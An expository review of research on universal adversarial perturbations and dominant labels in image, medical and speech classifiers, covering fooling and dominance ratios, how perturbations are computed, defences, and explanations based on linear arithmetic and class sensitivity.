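# Dominant labels and universal adversarial perturbations as features

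## What is a universal perturbation, and what would it mean for one to be a feature?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern, too faint for most people to notice, that changes an image classifier's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first described such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017), and found one for each of the six networks they tried. Researchers already knew that a tiny change computed for one picture can make a network mislabel that picture, but it was surprising that a single pattern could do the same to thousands of unrelated pictures.

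The discovery left open what the pattern is. It might be interference that hides whatever the network relies on, or a feature that counts as evidence for a class, as fur or wheels do. Several researchers hold the second view, but they use "feature" to make quite different claims, and evidence for one claim can provide no support for another.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns a raw score for each class. A computer stores the image as a list of brightness values between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The raw scores are called logits, and their list is the logit vector. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it produces 1,000 logits per picture.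 The label is the class with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities without changing their order.

A perturbation v is a list of small numbers, one for each value in the image, that an attacker adds to the image. The attacker computes an ordinary, or image-dependent, perturbation for one image and has to compute a new one for the next. A universal perturbation is a single v that the attacker adds to every image. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, point out that this is the only technical difference, so one can think of universality as an extra constraint on an ordinary perturbation.

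Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write k̂(x) for the label that the network gives to x, and they ask for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for images x drawn at random from the natural images

The first condition limits the pattern's size to at most ξ. The second requires the label to change with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ = 0.2 means it must change on at least 80% of images. Many later papers instead use δ for the perturbation itself. As Park and colleagues remark, no natural cutoff separates universal patterns from the rest, and the researcher decides what counts as "most images".

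The second condition compares the network's new label with its earlier one, not with the true label, so an image that moves from a wrong label to the right one counts as a success. The condition also doesn't restrict which labels the images can move to. Most images end up with one of a few dominant labels, but this is an empirical finding that the definition doesn't require.

### How small is small?

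Most studies measure the size of a pattern with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the pattern's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm to 2,000 or the ℓ∞ norm to 10. An average image in their test set has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so either limit is about 4% of the image's norm.

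However, the two limits allow different patterns. The ℓ∞ limit lets all 150,528 values change by as much as 10 each, which can produce an ℓ2 norm of nearly 3,900, above the ℓ2 limit of 2,000. The ℓ2 limit allows a pattern that changes 400 values by 100 each and no others, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

The usual perturbation budget is an ℓ∞ limit of 10, written as 10/255 in papers that rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) use it throughout their survey, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that changes of only 2 brightness levels, tailored to each picture, are often enough to damage an ordinary ImageNet network badly. A comparison that gives universal and image-dependent perturbations the same budget therefore tends to give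 the image-dependent kind a larger budget than it needs.

### Two ways of counting success

An untargeted perturbation only has to change the label, while a targeted one has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand. Untargeted perturbations are measured by the fooling ratio, the share of images whose label changes, and targeted ones by the targeted fooling ratio, the share that receive the target label. Some papers call the targeted fooling ratio the attack success rate.

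Suppose a network labels 20 photographs correctly, two of them sea lions, and an attacker adds a universal pattern with "sea lion" as its target. The two sea lions keep their label. Of the other 18 pictures, 12 become "sea lion", 3 receive some other wrong label and 3 keep their original label. The label has changed on 15 of the 20 pictures, so the fooling ratio is 75%. Since 14 of the 20 now have the target label, the targeted fooling ratio is 70% by Park and colleagues' definition. Weng and colleagues exclude pictures that already belong to the target class, and would report 12 out of 18, or 67%. The choice of definition hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but it does with ten equally common classes, because a pattern with no effect would score about 10% by Park and colleagues' definition and close to zero by Weng and colleagues'.

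The two ratios can differ widely for the same pattern. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed universal patterns with "sea lion" as the target for several ImageNet networks. On VGG16, the pattern changed 93.5% of predicted labels, and the network classified 82.8% of images as sea lions. On AlexNet, an older network, the pattern changed 90.5% of predicted labels, but the network classified only 49.4% of images as sea lions. So a high fooling ratio is weak evidence that a targeted pattern produces its target label.

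### Finding the pattern

Shafahi and colleagues start with a blank pattern and add it to every image in a batch of training images. They then measure the network's loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the original label. For each image, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pattern would raise the loss fastest. They average these directions over the batch, move the pattern a short step along the average, trim whatever exceeds the budget, and repeat with a new batch. Averaging cancels out changes that raise the loss on some images but lower it on others, so the pattern builds up changes that work on many images. They also cap the loss for each image so that one image with a very large loss can't dominate the average. For a targeted pattern, the steps instead lower the loss for the target label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues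 had used a slower procedure. They took the images one at a time and, whenever the pattern failed to change an image's label, added the smallest extra change that did.

### The 2017 results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each of their patterns from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 other images. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the fooling ratios on six kinds of network ranged from 78% to 94%. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) gives comparison figures for random patterns within the same limit on the same kinds of network.

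| Network | Random pattern, ℓ∞ limit 10 | Universal pattern, ℓ∞ limit 10 | Universal pattern, ℓ2 limit 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The size of the perturbation alone does not explain the effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random pattern would need an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000, ten times their limit, to change the label of a typical image. The patterns were not overfitted to their training images either, since their fooling ratios were almost the same on new images. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

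Fooling rates have since risen. With the same ℓ∞ budget, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reached between 92.9% and 98.4% on five networks of the same generation. Universal perturbations also fool vision transformers, a newer design that relates patches of the image to one another instead of sliding small filters across it. The perturbations in *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) fooled three of these on 83% to 93% of images.

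### What "feature" can mean

A fooling ratio of 90% can have quite different causes, and calling the perturbation a feature is one way to explain it. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, "feature" usually refers to something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction in its activity, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains. In the debate over universal perturbations, it refers to something in the input and can imply three claims.

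**The network responds to the pattern alone as it would to a class.** A pattern that raises the score for "sea lion" by itself is a feature of the network, whether or not any real sea lion displays it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues make a strong version of this claim when they write that "universal perturbations contain dominant features, and images behave like noise to them". One can check the claim by feeding the network the pattern without a picture and examining the logits.

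The definition of a universal perturbation concerns only the sum x + v, so it does not guarantee the result. Networks are not linear, and the logits for a sum of two inputs are generally not the sum of their logits. The best-known adversarial example, though image-dependent, shows the difference. Adding a faint pattern to an image of a panda made the network classify it as a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, but the network classified the pattern alone as a "nematode" with low confidence (Buckner, 2020, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*).

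Measurements inside the network give some support to the idea that a universal pattern dominates the network's response to a photograph. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) measured the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the deep layers, photographs carrying a universal pattern produced abnormally low entropy, close to that produced by the pattern alone. This evidence is indirect, because two inputs can produce the same entropy while activating entirely different neurons.

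**People can recognise the class in the pattern.** Park and colleagues magnified universal patterns for ten broad classes and saw bird shapes, the heads of dogs and cats, outlines of cars, and mushrooms. They saw no such shapes in image-dependent patterns. However, the observers knew which class to look for, so a tougher test would ask people who do not. Buckner describes a similar experiment by Zhou and Firestone, in which volunteers chose among possible labels for nonsense images that fool networks. For most of the images, they picked the machine's label more often than expected by chance.

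A pattern can make a network favour a class that people wouldn't recognize in it. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr found a pattern of faint diamond stripes that pushes almost any picture towards "frog" in a network trained on small images, though no person would say the stripes look like a frog.

**The pattern predicts the label in real images.** This is a claim about the data, and it would make sense even if no network had been trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry the image looks. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label across real images, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can spoil the correlation. The paper argues that many such features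 mean nothing to a human viewer, so if people recognise nothing in a pattern, that does not count against this claim.

Inspecting the original network's logits does not settle the question either, since the network may have learned a response that has no basis in the photographs. One has to go back to the data, for example by training a new network on images whose only link to their labels is the perturbation and then testing it on ordinary photographs. Even a positive result would show only that a property correlates with the label, and would leave open the philosophical question of whether the objects themselves have that property. Buckner compares useful but inscrutable features to lens flare, which helps to predict where the light sources in a scene are, although it is partly a product of the lens and is not part of the scene.

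The results so far are not fully consistent across the three claims. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns, although they contain recognisable birds and dogs, carry much less of this predictive signal than image-dependent ones. Yet in Zhang, Benz and colleagues' analysis, image-dependent patterns behave like noise when the network receives them without their images.

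## How strongly do universal perturbations concentrate predictions on a few labels?

An untargeted universal perturbation gives most ImageNet pictures the same few labels, although any of the 999 wrong labels for each picture would count as a success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported this in their original study, after adding a perturbation to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and tracking which labels GoogLeNet then gave to each class.

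### The label graph

They drew the result as a directed graph, with a point for each of the 1,000 labels and arrows between them. An arrow runs from label i to label j when most images of class i are classified as j under the perturbation. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so if 30 of the 50 tabby cats were classified as "pillow", an arrow would run from "tabby cat" to "pillow".

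GoogLeNet's graph split into disjoint groups of labels, with no arrows between groups. Within each group, nearly all the arrows pointed to a single label, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called a dominant label.

Disjoint groups would be likely even if the arrows pointed at random, because a class can have only one majority destination, and a graph with at most one arrow leaving each label usually splits into separate pieces. The convergence of arrows on a few labels is more notable, because a thousand random arrows would rarely give any one label as many as ten.

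The dominant labels emerged even though the search procedure did not target any particular label. Each step pushed an image into the nearest other class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, but later experiments cast doubt on this explanation.

The graph is a crude measure of concentration. An arrow looks the same whether 26 or all 50 of a class's images moved to the same label, and a class whose images scatter over many labels has no arrow.

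### Counting the images

The dominance ratio, D_k, counts images instead. Rank the labels by how many perturbed images receive them, and write n₁ for the count of the most frequent label, n₂ for the next, and N for the total number of images. Then

D_k = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k) / N

If predictions were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, D_1 would be 0.1% and D_5 would be 0.5%.

Ye and colleagues reported this ratio for nine networks in their 2022 paper on FG-UAP, a method for computing universal perturbations. FG-UAP tries to make the network's last-layer features for a perturbed picture as different as possible from those for the clean picture. It uses no labels, and its objective does not reward giving different pictures the same features. The three DeiT networks in the table are vision transformers of increasing size, and the other six are convolutional.

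| Network | Fooling ratio | D_1 | D_3 | D_5 | Most frequent label (ImageNet class number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77% | 35.18% | 53.66% | 60.64% | 721 |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53% | 82.15% | 83.71% | 84.49% | 109 (brain coral) |
| VGG16 | 98.45% | 93.32% | 95.43% | 95.95% | 109 (brain coral) |
| VGG19 | 97.77% | 93.45% | 94.28% | 94.78% | 109 (brain coral) |
| ResNet50 | 96.23% | 51.24% | 82.77% | 91.64% | 971 |
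| ResNet152 | 95.59% | 86.42% | 91.51% | 93.16% | 854 |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54% | 78.10% | 81.95% | 83.29% | 815 |
| DeiT-S | 83.47% | 63.79% | 72.40% | 74.12% | 828 |
| DeiT-B | 85.58% | 79.32% | 80.44% | 81.09% | 879 |

VGG16 labels 46,660 of the 50,000 perturbed images (93.32%) "brain coral", whereas an even spread across the 1,000 labels would give about 50 images each. The second and third most frequent labels together account for another 1,055 images, and the remaining 997 labels account for 2,285. For all nine networks, the most frequent label is also the one the network gives to the perturbation alone, which hints that the network may be classifying the perturbation rather than the image.

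A high fooling ratio does not guarantee a high dominance ratio. AlexNet and VGG19 have the same fooling ratio, 97.77%, but the top label takes 93% of the images on VGG19 and only 35% on AlexNet. AlexNet's top five labels together take 61%, with the rest spread over the other 995 labels. ResNet50 is in between, since its top label takes barely half the images but its top five take 92%. Network design doesn't explain these differences in any simple way, since ResNet152 is a deeper version of ResNet50 and its top label takes 86%. Ye and colleagues give one figure per network and don't report how much it varies over repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

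The vision transformers' D_1 values, from 64% to 79%, are modest partly because the perturbation leaves more pictures with their original labels, which are spread over all the classes. On DeiT-B, the perturbation changes the label of 85.58% of pictures, and 79.32% of all pictures get the top label, so roughly 93% of the changed pictures went to a single label. The same calculation gives about 90% for ResNet152 and 53% for ResNet50.

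Ye and colleagues also computed targeted perturbations for VGG16. With ten randomly chosen target classes, between 73% and 84% of images received the target label. With "brain coral", the dominant label under the untargeted perturbation, the share was 93.73%, only slightly more than the untargeted perturbation had achieved. Brain coral was therefore an easier label to reach than any of the ten random ones.

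### Does the concentration hold on new images?

Ye and colleagues' description implies, but does not state, that they measured these ratios on the same 50,000 validation images they used to fit each perturbation. If so, the ratios could partly reflect quirks of those images, though another of their experiments makes a large effect unlikely. When they fitted the perturbations to only 1,000 images, one per class, the fooling ratios of the six convolutional networks fell by less than one percentage point, even though nearly all the test images were new. They did not report dominance ratios for that experiment.

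In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) fitted a perturbation for VGG16 to ImageNet's training images and tested it on the validation images. It changed 97.4% of the predictions, and VGG16 classified 90.1% of the images as "brain coral". When they instead added random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the predictions, VGG16 classified only 50 of the 50,000 images as "brain coral", which is what an even spread across the 1,000 classes would give. So VGG16 doesn't default to "brain coral" whenever an image is degraded.

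The few images whose predicted labels don't change are mostly the same for each perturbation. Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG16, each of which left the labels of between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 images unchanged. Any two of the five shared more than 1,000 of these resistant images, compared with fewer than 40 expected by chance. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges or repetitive patterns.

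*Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) used 40,000 validation images to search for a perturbation that makes the network's output for the perturbed image resemble its output for the perturbation alone. On the remaining 10,000 images, the top label took between 78% and 93% of predictions across four networks. Because the objective rewards dominance, these figures cannot show that dominance arises without being optimized for, but they do show how strong it can become. On VGG19 the top label's share was 92.93%, slightly below the 93.45% that FG-UAP reached without optimizing for dominance.

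### The winning label is not fixed

In the FG-UAP table, three of the nine networks share the dominant label "brain coral", and each of the other six has a different one. A single network's dominant label can also change with the method or the images. VGG16's was "brain coral" in two of the experiments above but "sock" in *Dominant Patterns*. When Ye and colleagues repeated that last experiment with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, VGG16's label changed to "church" and DenseNet121's changed from "carton" to "theater curtain", while VGG19 kept "common iguana" and ResNet152 kept "theater curtain".

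The share of images given the dominant label varied much less than the label itself. VGG16 classified 84% of the images as "sock" under one perturbation and 85% as "church" under another. A network can therefore be highly prone to dominance without always favoring the same label, and a statement such as "VGG16's dominant label is brain coral" holds only for a particular method and set of images used to fit the perturbation.

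### A replication with 20 classes

Waris Radji, an engineering student, repeated the 2017 experiment on a smaller scale in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*. Radji used VOC2012, a photograph collection with 20 classes such as "cat", "bus" and "sofa", and adapted VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, to those classes. The network labelled 75% of validation images correctly. Radji fitted the perturbation to 1,000 of those images with an ℓ2 limit of 2,000. It reached a fooling ratio of 56%, below Radji's target of 80%, and a plot for the validation set shows a ratio closer to 40%.

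Unlike the original, Radji's label graph gives each arrow a weight, the number of images that moved from one label to the other. Some labels again drew in many images, but the graph also had a pattern that the GoogLeNet study had not described. A layout program that places strongly linked labels close together grouped animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, since labels often changed within a category, such as from cat to dog.

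Radji gives no dominance ratio, so we cannot tell how much weaker the concentration was than on ImageNet. The semantic grouping may also reflect ordinary classification errors, since the network already mislabelled a quarter of the unperturbed images and networks tend to confuse similar things. Many VOC2012 photographs also contain objects of several classes, such as a person walking a dog, and a small perturbation may be enough to switch the label between them. A perturbation that fools only half the images may mostly be changing the labels of images that were already ambiguous to the network.

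### Sound recordings

Dominant labels also occur in audio classification. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a small network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes: ten spoken commands such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". They call a class dominant if a perturbation makes the network misclassify at least a chosen share of inputs as that class, and they set the share at one third or more. By this standard, AlexNet's top label, with 35% of the images, would only just qualify.

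"Left", "unknown" or both dominated the misclassifications for nine of ten untargeted perturbations, and "up" accounted for 92% of them for the tenth. When the search was barred from moving recordings towards "left", "unknown" became the most frequent wrong label for nine of ten new perturbations. When both labels were barred, the most frequent wrong label was "up" for seven perturbations, "right" for two and "go" for one. Excluding the dominant labels therefore made the errors concentrate on other labels instead of spreading out.

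These shares cover only recordings that the network classified correctly before the perturbation and incorrectly after it, so they are not directly comparable with D_1, which counts every perturbed input. The perturbations fooled the network on at most about 69% of the recordings in any class.

### Medical images

Medical classifiers often have only a few classes, which limits the share of predictions a perturbation can change by sending every image to one dominant label. If K classes are equally common, that share is 1 − 1/K, or 99.9% for 1,000 classes, 75% for four and 50% for two.

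Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested seven kinds of network on skin photographs with seven classes, retinal scans with four and chest X-rays with two. They computed the perturbations from the networks' gradients. On the retinal scans, most fooling ratios were between 69% and 75%, close to the limit reached when every image gets the same label. The counts of predicted labels confirmed that the networks they describe assigned most of these images to one diagnosis.

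The X-rays show that a universal perturbation can work well without a dominant label, at least when there are only two classes. On Inception V3, a convolutional network, the perturbation had a fooling ratio of 81.7%. It mostly swapped the two labels, so the network classified healthy chests as "pneumonia" and pneumonia as "normal". Since the classes were equally common, a fooling ratio that high means neither label could cover more than about 68% of the images. On VGG16 and VGG19, however, the fooling ratio was close to 50% and nearly all images received the same label.

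Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used the same kinds of images but no gradients. They tried random wave-like changes to the perturbation and kept a change if it lowered the network's total confidence in its original labels. Dominant labels appeared again in the predictions on images not used in the search, though they were often different labels.

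| Images and network | Hirano and colleagues, with gradients | Koga and Takemoto, without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, Inception V3 | actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma | benign keratosis |
| Skin, VGG16 | benign keratosis | basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis |
| Retina, Inception V3 | abnormal new blood vessels | new blood vessels or diabetic swelling |
| Retina, ResNet50 | diabetic swelling | abnormal new blood vessels |
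| X-ray, Inception V3 | none: the labels swap | pneumonia |
| X-ray, VGG16 | pneumonia | pneumonia |

The two columns differ in the size limits on the retinal perturbations as well as in the use of gradients. Still, the second column shows that dominance does not depend on following gradients. For the skin photographs, Hirano and colleagues suggest that rare diagnoses dominate because assigning every image to a rare class changes the most labels. Neither study reports a dominance ratio.

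### Networks trained to resist

Hirano and colleagues also retrained Inception V3 on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network, and repeated the cycle five times. This largely worked on retinal scans, where the fooling ratio fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, but about 40% of the healthy retinas were still misdiagnosed with diabetic swelling.

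On skin photographs, retraining lowered the fooling ratio only from 92.2% to 82.1%, and the dominant label kept changing. It was actinic keratosis in the third round, benign keratosis in the fourth and melanoma in the fifth. On X-rays, retraining created a dominant label where none had existed. Instead of swapping the labels, the network classified most images as "normal" by the fifth round. In both cases, one label could dominate the predictions even after the network had trained on the earlier perturbations.

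The more common defence, adversarial training, uses perturbations computed afresh for individual images throughout training. Weng and colleagues tested ResNet50 networks trained this way on ImageNet and found that directly optimised universal perturbations changed only about 10% to 26% of the predicted labels. At a fooling ratio of 13%, for example, 87% of the images keep their original, widely spread labels, so the top label can hold little more than 13% of the total.

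However, Weng and colleagues computed these perturbations on an ordinary ResNet50, so their result measures how well the perturbations transfer to the robust network. A perturbation computed on the robust network itself would be a fairer test, and the network might still assign the same label to most of the images it misclassified. I have found no dominance ratio for a robust network.

### Models that match images with text

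None has been found either for models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and captions, although researchers were still studying universal attacks involving them in 2025. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on CLIP itself, while *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to construct universal targeted attacks on other models.

Measuring dominance on CLIP would require the user to choose a set of candidate labels, because CLIP has no fixed classes. Its image encoder turns the picture into a vector, its text encoder does the same for each candidate label, and CLIP predicts the label whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. D_1 would therefore depend on the labels chosen. A perturbation that sends 90% of pictures to "coral" might divide the same pictures among "brain coral", "coral reef" and "sea sponge" if the candidates included all three.

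## Why does one label win when nobody chose it?

Most images end up with the same new label partly because of simple arithmetic, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

### The linear case

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the values in the image. For class k, with a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, the logit is

z_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. When an attacker adds a pattern v to the image, the logit becomes

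z_k(x + v) = z_k(x) + w_k·v

The last term does not depend on x, so the pattern shifts the logit of class k by the same amount on every image. The class with the largest shift therefore gains on all the others, whatever the image.

Suppose there are three classes and the pattern shifts their logits by +3, 0 and −1.

| Image | Logits before | Logits after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | moves from class 2 to class 1 |
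| B | (0, 4, 1) | (3, 4, 0) | stays in class 2 |
| C | (0, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 2) | moves from class 3 to class 1 |
| D | (−5, 2, 2.5) | (−2, 2, 1.5) | moves from class 3 to class 2 |
| E | (2, 1, 0) | (5, 1, −1) | stays in class 1 |

Whether an image changes its label depends on how far ahead its original class was. The pattern raises class 1 by 3 relative to class 2, which overcomes the lead of 2 in image A but not the lead of 4 in image B. In image D, class 1 starts so far behind that the image moves to class 2 instead, so a weak pattern can move images to different classes. Tripling the pattern makes the shifts +9, 0 and −3, and all five images then belong to class 1. Unless two classes tie for the largest shift, a strong enough pattern always gives a linear classifier a single dominant label, even if the attacker never picked one.

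### What it costs to use one label

No image can leave class 1 in this example, because the perturbation lowers every other class's score relative to class 1's. The same is true of the class with the largest shift in any linear classifier. If the classifier gives its K labels equally often, a universal perturbation can therefore change the labels of at most 1 − 1/K of the images, which is the limit from the medical studies. Sending every image to one label reaches that limit. With 1,000 classes, only one image in a thousand keeps its label, and with ten classes, one in ten does.

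In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and computed a universal perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of 8. The perturbation reduced overall accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%. Accuracy fell in every class except "bird", as one would expect if the network were classifying most pictures as birds. When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy dropped to around 10% or less in all ten, including "bird". An attacker could not use these class-specific perturbations in practice, because choosing the right one requires knowing the picture's class in advance.

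Vadillo and colleagues likewise found, in experiments on spoken commands, almost no new errors among recordings that already belonged to a dominant class. Their ten untargeted perturbations fooled the network on 37.9% of recordings on average, or 41.7% with the dominant classes left out, so dominance lowered the rate by about four percentage points. Both figures are well below the linear limit for 12 classes, 91.7%, so something other than that limit kept the rate low.

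Aiming at several labels also means a smaller shift toward each, because they share one perturbation budget. Suppose an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can raise the logit of either of two classes by 10, using patterns that are at right angles to each other. A pattern that raises both logits equally can raise each by only about 7.1. Compared with aiming only at the first class, this pattern also fools images that are close to the second class and far from the first, but it no longer fools images that need a shift of 8 or 9 to reach either. Which choice fools more images depends on how far ahead the logits of the original classes are. With a small budget, the perturbation is therefore likely, but not certain, to concentrate on one label.

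### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, units switch on or off depending on the input, so the same pattern can raise a logit on one image and lower it on another. The label swap on chest X-rays in Hirano and colleagues' study is an example. No pattern could cause this swap in a linear classifier, because a pattern that favours "pneumonia" on one image would favour it on all of them.

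But near any single image, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients of its logits at that image. If these gradients are similar across images, the linear argument still holds approximately.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for this similarity on CaffeNet. For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation points straight across the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal logits. They scaled the perturbations to the same length and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds directions and ranks them by how much of the collection each accounts for. A small number of directions accounted for most of the collection. A random mixture of the top 100, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with about 10% for a completely random pattern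 of the same norm.

A linear classifier would produce a similar result. Its boundary between classes i and j is perpendicular to w_i − w_j, so with 1,000 classes these directions all lie in a space of at most 999 dimensions, while the image has roughly 150,000. CaffeNet seems to respond similarly enough across images for one pattern to push many of them the same way. However, this does not explain why a particular label wins.

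### Do dominant labels occupy more space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesize that dominant labels have large regions, where a label's region is the set of all possible images to which the network gives that label. The idea is intuitive because a push in an arbitrary direction is more likely to end in a large region than in a small one.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that a label dominates because its region of image space is large. They assumed that region size is the only cause of dominance and that the share of images a label attracts is proportional to that size, and noted that the original study had stated neither assumption. VGG16 classified about 90% of perturbed images as "brain coral", so under these assumptions that label's region would have to be about nine times as large as the other 999 combined. Random noise should then also make VGG16 classify most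 images as "brain coral", but it almost never did.

This rules out the strict version of the hypothesis, but a looser version could still be true. The "brain coral" region could extend a long way in the few directions that universal perturbations use. Random noise would rarely reach it, because in a space with so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction.

Zhang and colleagues make another argument, which does not depend on proportionality. They fitted perturbations to images from a single class and tested them on images from all classes. In their supplementary results, each of eight training classes led to a different dominant label.

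| Class used to fit the perturbation | Dominant label |
|---|---|
| Carbonara | Brain coral |
| Quilt | Candle |
| Miniature pinscher | Irish wolfhound |
| Accordion | Peacock |
| Tow truck | Dome |
| Scoreboard | Pillow |
| Sussex spaniel | Timber wolf |
| Shield | German short-haired pointer |

Repeating the search with the same class usually gave the same dominant label. The size of a region is fixed once the network is trained, so it cannot explain why the dominant label changes with the images used in the search. Even if the network has several large regions and these images determine which one the search finds, something other than size decides between them. Similarity between classes may be part of the explanation, since both dog breeds in the left column led to another member of the dog family. It cannot be the whole explanation, because shields also led to a dog.

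Vadillo and colleagues measured the regions more directly. They generated one million random inputs for their speech network, drawing every value of the sound wave independently from the full permitted range. The network classified all of them as "silence", which never dominated under a universal perturbation. "Left" was one of the two labels that usually dominated, and if it filled even one part in 200,000 of the input space, a million samples would almost certainly have included it. The hypothesis therefore fails for this network as a claim about total volume. The test does not measure how much of the space near real recordings each label fills, because such random inputs sound nothing like speech.

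### Sensitivity to particular classes

Vadillo and colleagues propose instead that a network is more sensitive to the patterns it associates with some classes than to others. They first tracked three quantities as the search built each perturbation: the fooling rate, the share of recordings misclassified as the dominant class, and the network's confidence in that class when given the perturbation alone. The fooling rate had an average correlation of 0.87 with the share and 0.79 with the confidence. The correlation between the share and the confidence was 0.91. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because any quantities that grow during a search will be correlated.

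Their next experiment was a stronger test. They searched for a pattern that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class t when it received nothing else:

maximise f_t(v) subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ 0.1

Here f_t(v) is the network's confidence in class t. The search used no recordings, so it did not reward fooling the network on speech. It started from faint random noise and produced 100 patterns for each of the 12 classes, which were then added to the test recordings.

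| Target class | Average fooling rate | Share of the errors that went to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 32.6% | 96% |
| Unknown | 30.3% | 95% |
| Up | 25.5% | 93% |
| Stop | 25.1% | 92% |
| No | 23.5% | 93% |
| Right | 23.3% | 92% |
| Go | 23.0% | 92% |
| Down | 22.6% | 87% |
| Off | 21.6% | 92% |
| On | 19.5% | 88% |
| Silence | 17.9% | 84% |
| Yes | 16.9% | 83% |

The patterns for "left" fooled the network nearly as often as the ordinary universal perturbations, which averaged 37.9%. The two most effective targets, "left" and "unknown", were also the labels that usually dominated in the untargeted experiments. "Up" came third, and it was the label that most often dominated when the search could not use those two. The match is not perfect, since "stop" and "no" never dominated, although they scored slightly higher than "right" and "go", which did.

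Excluding the best labels weakened the attack only slightly. The average fooling rate fell from 37.9% to 34.9% without "left", and to 33.8% without both "left" and "unknown". So differences in sensitivity affect which label wins, but concentration does not require one exceptionally easy label.

Vadillo and colleagues describe the sensitivity as a response to patterns in the data. Their experiment shows only that the network associates a pattern with "left", so the pattern is a feature of the network. The experiment does not show that real recordings of the word contain the pattern, or explain why the network is more sensitive to "left" than to "yes".

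If a few overly influential features let one label win, reducing their influence should weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues tried this with a method they call Democratic Training. They altered clean images so that a few neurons accounted for most of a layer's activity, then trained the network to label these images correctly. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. This fits the sensitivity account, although training on altered images can make a network more robust for other reasons.

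### Directions shared by many recordings

Vadillo and colleagues also looked for a geometric explanation by extending the analysis of decision boundaries to speech. Before a recording reaches their network, a fixed calculation turns the 16,000 values of the sound wave into 3,960 coefficients, which describe how the energy at different pitches changes over time. The researchers computed a small label-changing perturbation for each recording separately and applied the singular value decomposition to the resulting changes in the coefficients.

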